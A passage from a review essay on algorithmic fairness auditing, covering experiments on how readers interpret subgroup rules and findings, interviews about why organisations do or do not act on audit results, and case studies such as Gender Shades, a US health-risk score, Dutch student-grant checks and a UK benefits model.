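People who understood the rule less well also objected to it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of nine on comprehension, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The relationship was much weaker in the second study, where the correlation between disliking a rule and understanding it was 0.11. Saha and colleagues worry that unfair systems could go unchallenged if the people who understand them least are also the least likely to protest. The second result doesn't give that worry much support, but a company still shouldn't treat a lack of complaints about its published audit as approval.

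Education made a larger difference than any of the rules. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. A company that tests its report only on its own graduate staff may therefore overestimate how well applicants will understand it. In the second study, people's confidence in applying the rule was unrelated to their scores, so asking applicants whether they understood would not correct the overestimate.

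### Groups shown by example

Some auditors have no list of attributes. For instance, an auditor testing a system that recognises objects in photographs may have only the photographs and the system's errors. Software can group similar errors, but a person then has to work out what each group has in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well 15 computer-science students could look at groups of 20 photographs and describe in words where an object-recognition model was failing. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 of the groups, and the other 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

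Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions. For example, if a student wrote that the model failed on "broccoli on pizza", the researchers measured the model's accuracy on new photographs of broccoli on pizza. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for broccoli in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the descriptions.

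| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random samples. About half of the descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, so a company that acted on them could easily waste money collecting data to fix a problem that didn't exist.

Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the programs' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the programs look for errors. A program might pick out 20 photographs of trains in snow that the model got wrong and leave out hundreds that the model got right. Everyone will agree that the 20 show trains in snow, but the model may be no worse at recognising trains in snow than trains in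 general. An auditor who searches for the worst subgroup and reports its disparity without testing it on new data makes the same mistake.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the programs' groups, and for 30% each student gave a different description. Three managers shown such a group in an audit report might each fix a different problem.

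An explicit rule such as "women under 25" avoids much of this because it defines who belongs to the subgroup. Two readers can then count the same people and calculate the same gap, and the auditor can test the rule on new records. However, Johnson and colleagues did not compare examples with rules, and their participants saw photographs of everyday objects, not data about people. An auditor who has only examples can write a description, test it on new records, and print the examples beside it as illustrations.

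### Reading logical rules

A written rule can still be hard to read. Researchers have compared *decision sets*, in which each if-then rule applies independently, with *rule lists*, in which a rule applies only if no earlier one did. In a rule list that begins "if under 25, high risk; otherwise, if female, medium risk", the second rule covers only women aged 25 and over, but a reader who skips to it may think it covers all women.

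*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues described a system's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. Each audit entry should therefore be understandable without the others. An auditor who takes subgroups from a decision tree should write out every condition on the path instead of using labels such as "the remaining customers".

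Evidence on layout is less consistent. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study in which structured text worked better than trees or tables for finding the conditions that lead to a particular action. Lage and colleagues cite a study on credit scoring in which people were more accurate with tables. The best layout probably depends on the task. A sentence may work better for showing who is in a subgroup, and a table for comparing several subgroups.

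Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out what makes decision sets hard to use. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was right, or decide whether it would still be right if one fact changed.

Newly defined concepts slowed people down the most, by about six seconds each. Each extra line added about one second, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same terms made little difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. An auditor who defines "Segment C" on page 2 and flags it on page 9 is therefore likely to slow readers down,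 while repeating "women under 25" adds almost no time.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have dealt with harder rules by taking longer, which a busy manager might not do. The experiments also excluded most of the 900 people recruited, largely for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules.

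Questions about a changed fact were the hardest, and participants answered them significantly less accurately than questions that asked for a prediction. An applicant who asks "would this finding still apply to me if I were 26?" is asking such a question, so clear age boundaries matter. Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules and the length of the rules' results, but not the number of conditions that define a group, so it remains unclear how much harder "disabled women under 25" is to understand than "women under 25".

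Readers can misunderstand "and" even in a short rule. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) warns that people sometimes take it to add groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". A reader who does this with "age under 25 AND sex = female" will think it covers everyone who is under 25 or female. For the lender with 10,000 applicants, that would be 5,000 people instead of 400. Writing "women under 25" removes the ambiguity, and printing the number of people in the subgroup can help readers notice the mistake.

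Readers may also find longer rules more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected almost 3,000 judgements from 390 people about which of two rules was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. People did not prefer shorter rules in general, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones. The rules in each pair generally covered similar numbers of cases, so the extra detail itself may have persuaded people. In an audit, adding a condition either shrinks a subgroup or leaves it the same size, so a very specific finding may seem more credible when it rests on fewer people.

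People seem to dislike raw rules. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of software that explains radiotherapy risks, 29 participants gave raw rules an average interpretability rating of 2.06, compared with 3.85 for a ranked list of clinical factors and 3.45 for a radar chart. This supports translating database conditions into plain terms, but the ratings measure only what people liked. In the FairAware experiment, seven participants named the diagram of possible causes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them used it for its intended task.

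### Telling people where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, went beyond comprehension and measured decisions. They asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, and the others saw answers from a simulated AI. The researchers described the AI as 90% accurate but had made it much less accurate on two types of item in each task. Half of this group also saw a warning on those items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

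In two of the three tasks, people who had both the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and eight for birds. But there was no significant overall difference in any task between people who had the AI with the warnings and people who had it without them, which is the comparison that isolates the warnings' effect. With only about 25 people per version of each task, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

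The warnings clearly helped with one group of birds, two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People without the warning tended to accept the AI's mistakes, while those with it looked for themselves and did significantly better. For hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the items they covered. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong about very short reviews but had no good way to judge those reviews themselves.

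The same may be true of audits. A recruiter who learns that a tool wrongly rejects many qualified women under 25 can reread their applications, but one who learns only that the tool's scores are unreliable for that group may have nothing better to use than the scores. An audit entry is more likely to change a decision if it also includes what the reader can check or do instead.

None of these experiments varied the contents of an audit report and measured what readers then decided. Cabrera and colleagues came closest, but their subgroups were made up of pictures and reviews, not people, and the only figure they disclosed was the AI's accuracy or error rate. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed some participants how many cases a rule covered and how often it was right, but asked only which rule seemed more plausible. None of them tested whether readers could interpret a p-value or a confidence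 interval. The case for reporting a gap with its confidence interval therefore rests on statistical reasoning, not on evidence that it helps readers make better decisions.

Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily by planting a disparity in a lender's data and giving managers different versions of the same report. One version might give only p-values, while another might give the number of people, both approval rates and an interval for the gap between them. The managers would then decide which subgroup to investigate first and whether to keep using the system. If half of them chose the right subgroup with the first version, the experiment would need about 170 managers per version to reliably detect an improvement to 65% with the second. With 35 per version, the size of each group in the FairAware study, it could reliably detect only an improvement of about 33 percentage points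 or more.

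## Interviews and case reports on whether organisations act

Companies rarely let outsiders watch what they do with an audit finding, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with developers and auditors about what stops organisations from acting, and from a few public cases in which someone later checked what had changed. Interviewees may misremember or protect their employer, and the famous cases are probably not typical. Neither source can show how often organisations act, but interviewees give fairly consistent reasons why they don't.

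### No process and no owner

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, so their interviewees probably cared about fairness more than most developers do. Even so, most interviewees said that their employers did not generally reward the work, and they often did it in their own time. In the survey, 21% said that their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said that it gave fairness none.

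The survey's figures imply that about 31% of all respondents worked on a team that had found a possible fairness issue, and 21% worked on one that had tried to fix an issue. As a rough estimate, then, about two-thirds of respondents whose teams found a problem also reported an attempted fix, though some people may have left the survey between the two questions. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether the fixes worked.

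Few organisations seem to have a routine for assigning someone to act on a finding. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed 11 practitioners at work and surveyed another 56. Of the 31 who answered a question about process, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it did not, and 11 weren't sure. Of the 24 who answered a question about what leads them to test for fairness, 22 said demand from stakeholders was important.

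In workshops at three technology companies, researchers helped seven product teams plan tests that would compare their systems' performance between groups. Each team had two sessions, two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to continue the work in between. None had discussed the plan again by the second session, although some had other fairness work under way. Several teams also said that managers wanted evidence of a disparity before they would pay for testing, but the teams needed the testing to get that evidence. An outside audit can supply the evidence, but the team that receives it may still have no budget to respond.

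*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews across 23 countries, points to similar gaps. It concludes that organisations need to agree on a definition of fairness with the people concerned, choose metrics to match, and set up a formal process. An auditor can't do this for them, but can ask the organisation to name a person to respond to each flagged subgroup and set a date for the response. None of these studies tested whether asking for this helps.

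### Missing data and arbitrary groups

A company needs to know who belongs to a subgroup to investigate a disparity or check that a fix has worked, but many companies lack this information. Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees made software for US schools, where privacy law and district policies typically prevent them from collecting pupils' race or sex. Figures for a whole school are a poor substitute because, as one interviewee pointed out, a school might use the product only with its gifted pupils, or only with those who need extra help. A team that made hiring software built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

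Some companies take a lack of demographic data as a sign that their tools are fair. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts involved with New York City's hiring law. One described clients who did not record ethnicity or gender because it was "sensitive", and who argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. Another had a client with no gender data that assumed half its applicants were men and half were women, because the US population is split that way. An audit using those invented labels would not measure how the tool treats women.

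Teams also struggle to decide which groups to examine. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees said the right groups depend on the product. For software that marks essays, whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more than ethnicity or gender. Of the survey respondents who answered a question about this, 62% said help identifying relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

Without such help, people start with whatever comes to mind. Deng and colleagues asked their 11 participants to build a model that would predict which Portuguese school pupils needed tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex. None of the seven considered that other information about a pupil might stand in for the missing attribute. A manager who reads about a gap affecting women could easily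 make the same mistake and delete the "sex" column, which may leave the gap unchanged and make it harder to measure.

In the company workshops, some teams prioritised groups that would be easy to help. One participant mentioned speakers of British English, whose problems the team could fix quickly, although language software serves other groups worse. Others considered which group's complaints would look worst in a headline, or which markets mattered most to the business. An audit report that ranks subgroups by the size of the gap and the number of people affected makes it harder for teams to choose on these grounds without saying so.

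### Taking the numbers at face value

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied what practitioners do once they have fairness metrics. They gave 30 practitioners hospital data and asked them to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted. Twenty already knew one of two popular fairness toolkits, and the other ten had a tutorial on one before a second, similar task.

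Twelve of the 30 calculated every metric the toolkit offered without considering which ones suited the task, and declared the model satisfactory once certain numbers looked good enough.

| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Most | 2 of 11 |

The pattern is plausible, but with so few people, even the difference between the top and bottom rows could be due to chance (the p-value is about 0.08). One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". The toolkits did prompt the ten newcomers to look for unfairness in their models' outputs, which they had not done on their own before.

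Discussion may improve how people think about fairness more than software does. The participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other fields chose metrics to suit the use, whereas half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. Some participants also said that the interviewer's questions had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. This evidence is weak, because people who seek out such discussions may already be more thoughtful, but it is a reason for auditors to present findings in person as well as in writing.

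Tools can also change which problem people choose to work on. Seven of Deng and colleagues' participants had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. A company might similarly respond to an audit by fixing the disparity its software can measure, even if another does more harm.

Several practitioners wanted something to show colleagues who don't write code. One survey respondent asked Deng and colleagues for reports to circulate inside the company and for scorecards to give customers and investors. Another complained that toolkits' metrics were too complicated to explain to business stakeholders, who want something "intuitive and meaningful". These requests don't show that a company would act on a readable report.

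### From a disparity to its cause

Developers can know that a gap exists without knowing how to close it. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees often couldn't work out why their systems treated groups differently, so they didn't know whether to collect more data, change the model or adjust its outputs. Some had spent a lot of time and money on attempts that failed. One developer said that the team's estimates of how much extra data it needed were often wrong, and that each attempt could take two weeks to produce a result.

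Teams also worried that a fix could make things worse. Of the survey respondents, 71% said that tools for predicting a fix's side effects on users would be very or extremely useful. Several teams preferred small local patches for this reason. One team's image-captioning software often labelled female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This removed the offensive captions without retraining the model, but users also lost accurate information about which people were doctors.

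Developers also have to persuade colleagues that a complaint reflects a wider problem. A product manager for translation software said that having "a hundred examples" of a problem would make it much easier to get agreement to fix it. The counts in an audit entry can help in the same way, because "The lender rejected 280 of 400 women under 25" is harder to dismiss as a one-off than a single applicant's complaint or a p-value.

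### Findings that nobody has to answer

New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no response to a low one. Even so, nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients, though they considered it a flawed target. Clients had taken the rule from elsewhere in employment practice.

An employer that wants to close a gap may be unable to, because the vendor controls the software and the law places no duty on vendors. Vendors were often reluctant to provide data for the audit. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and that getting what the audit needed had taken an aggressive approach. Others mentioned non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers.

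Auditors disagreed about whether to help clients reduce disparities. Two interviewees thought an independent auditor should only test and grade a system, because advising the client would compromise that independence. Five others offered such advice. Both positions are reasonable, but under the first, the client has to respond to the finding without advice from the person who understands it best.

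Some clients did react. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief: clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another said clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. An interviewee said the audits had made staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

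These accounts suggest a finding can change how a client talks and cooperates, but none describes a hiring tool that became fairer. The interviewees also had a commercial interest in the subject, and two said advising companies paid better than auditing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

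### Fear of lawsuits and headlines

A published disparity can become evidence against the company that published it. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that audit reports could support lawsuits or regulatory action, although another thought an individual jobseeker would face an impossible burden of proof. An employer that fears legal action has a reason to keep its report private. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, an employer that dislikes its audit result could simply not publish it. Some of the many employers for which *Null Compliance* found no report may have done this.

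Companies also fear the press. When Holstein and colleagues recruited interviewees, many contacts worried that their employer's name would leak to journalists, and often declined to take part. The researchers had to promise not to link findings to any person, team or company.

These studies show that companies are reluctant to publish and share information. They offer much less evidence that companies avoid writing findings down, perhaps because people who avoid this are unlikely to agree to an interview. Fear of bad publicity can also prompt companies to look for unfairness. One engineer told Holstein and colleagues that a team learns about unfairness when "someone raises hell online", and the workshop teams that imagined embarrassing headlines did so to decide which problems to look for. However, this favours groups that can complain publicly.

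### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (which makes Face++) that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They compared error rates by sex and skin type on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent the results to the companies before publishing them, with the companies' names, in early 2018.

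Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They also added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women, who had fared worst in the original audit:

| | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
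| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, both well above those of the original three.

This is some of the best evidence that an audit can lead to change, because it uses the same test before and after and includes companies that the first audit did not name. Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* and checked their own products, yet their error rates were still high. Naming a company seems to have mattered, not just describing a problem common to the industry.

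The comparison has three weaknesses, however. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so their software might also have improved. The audited companies knew which photographs the researchers had used, and may have improved more on that test than for customers. On these figures, Microsoft and Megvii clearly did better than the unaudited companies, but the test included only about 270 darker-skinned women, so the difference between IBM's 17.0% and Kairos's 22.5% could be due to chance.

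*Gender Shades* gave companies a specific subgroup, a large gap and a public test on which they could show improvement. It could not identify the cause, because the researchers saw only the software's outputs, but the companies could investigate that themselves. It also left open whether anyone should sell such software. Amazon disputed the method when Raji and Buolamwini published their results. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition service for a year. The timing suggests that political pressure influenced that decision more than an error rate published 17 months earlier did.

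### A health-risk score that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers could see what the software predicted as well as its scores. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

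Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score because the software used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure how much care they needed. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the software underestimated their needs.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People sometimes quote the second figure as if it counted patients who later received care.

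The researchers contacted the manufacturer before publication, and it reproduced the finding on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%. This account comes from the researchers themselves. The study does not show how many hospitals adopted a new version or how many more Black patients got extra care as a result.

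The company began working on a remedy before newspapers covered the story, so publicity can't have prompted it, though the company presumably knew that a paper was coming. When the study came out, New York State regulators also wrote to the company's parent, UnitedHealth Group. But engineers learned what to change from the diagnosis rather than from the regulators, and so avoided the dead ends that Holstein and colleagues' interviewees described. If the report had given only the gap in illness at each score, the company might have collected more data on Black patients, which would not have helped while the software was still predicting costs.

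### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for grant fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. The score depended on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. It didn't include ethnicity or migration background.

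In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students in the disputed cases they traced had a migration background. DUO stopped using the score while the government investigated. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, was among the organisations that then examined the system. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes its audit, which covered more than 250,000 students. DUO had no data on migration background, so the auditors used grouped figures from the national statistics office. They found that the score disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, who were more likely to meet the criteria for high risk.

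The minister of education apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Both decisions are public, so the evidence of action is stronger than in the health-risk case, where outsiders must rely on the researchers' account. The response also compensated people for past harm, unlike the new versions of face analysis software.

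DUO had already stopped using the score before Algorithm Audit published its results, so the audit report was not solely responsible for DUO's response. By then, journalists had made the issue public, students were challenging penalties in court, and the Netherlands was still dealing with an earlier scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The audit added figures for the whole student population. Disputed cases may not be typical of all investigations, because some students are more likely than others to hire a lawyer. The population figures avoided this problem and made it harder to treat the complaints as isolated errors.

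*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* notes that the law doesn't always require organisations to disclose audit reports, which makes it harder for other auditors to learn from them. Anyone could read the findings of this audit, including the students' lawyers.

### The UK benefit-advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and Robert Booth reported on it in the *Guardian* that December.

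The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups for investigation more often than others. It covered characteristics such as age, disability, marital status and nationality, but not race, sex or religion. The department redacted the details, so readers of the released version could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse, or by how much. Officials argued that publishing the details could help fraudsters avoid detection.

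The department continued to use the model, saying that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff makes the final decision on each claim. The department may have been right, because a trivial gap can be statistically significant when there are enough claims, as in the Staples simulation. Human review may also prevent some wrongful refusals, although it doesn't spare innocent people the delay and stress of an investigation. Readers could not judge either point because the released version left out who was affected, how many people that was and how large the gap was.

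Disclosure does conflict with fraud prevention here, but that doesn't justify removing every figure. The department could have published the size of the largest gap without naming the group, or given the full results to an equality regulator. A claimant who reads that the model is significantly more likely to wrongly select people from an unnamed group can't complain on that basis or feel reassured.

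### Whether the report made the difference

The table compares what readers could see in each case, what pressure the organisation faced, and what happened:

| Case | Group and gap public? | Cause identified? | Outside pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Megvii and IBM | Yes | No | Press coverage that named them | Lower error rates within months |
| Amazon and Kairos, up to August 2018 | No | No | Little aimed at their error rates | Error rates still high |
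| Health-risk score | Yes | Yes | Forthcoming paper, then regulators | A less biased version in tests |
| Dutch student grants | Yes | Yes | Press, parliament and courts | Score withdrawn, apology and repayment |
| UK benefit advances | No | No | Press and campaigners | Department kept the model |

The organisations whose reports had specific figures seem to be the ones that acted, but they also tended to face the most pressure, and five rows are too few to separate the two effects. Pressure may also have affected what some reports disclosed, since an organisation that expects a lawsuit has more reason to redact.

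Neither publicity nor information seems to be enough on its own. The UK department's analysis made national news, and the department carried on. Any face-analysis company could have learned from *Gender Shades*. Most plausibly, pressure makes an organisation respond and the report affects how it responds. Public anger could have pushed the health-software company to do something, but only the diagnosis showed that it should stop using cost as a measure of need.

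Acting was also more expensive for some organisations than for others. Microsoft could retrain a model and advertise the improvement. The UK department would have had to give up, or at least restrict, a tool that it believed was saving public money. The Dutch government took the most expensive step, but it also faced the strongest legal claims. Liability may therefore make companies more secretive about a disparity until it becomes public, and then make them pay sooner.

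The choice of cases also makes audits look more effective. Researchers and journalists write up the cases that drew attention, while a competent report that a manager filed and forgot goes unrecorded. New York provides a less dramatic sample. Between the two pymetrics audits, the pooled impact ratio for Asian applicants hardly changed, while Black applicants went from the lowest selection rate of the four largest groups to the highest. Neither audit explains why one gap persisted and the other reversed. The company may have changed its models in response to the first audit, different employers may have used the tool, or different people may have applied. A follow-up report could help readers distinguish these explanations by repeating the earlier comparison with the same reference group and listing what the company had changed between audits.
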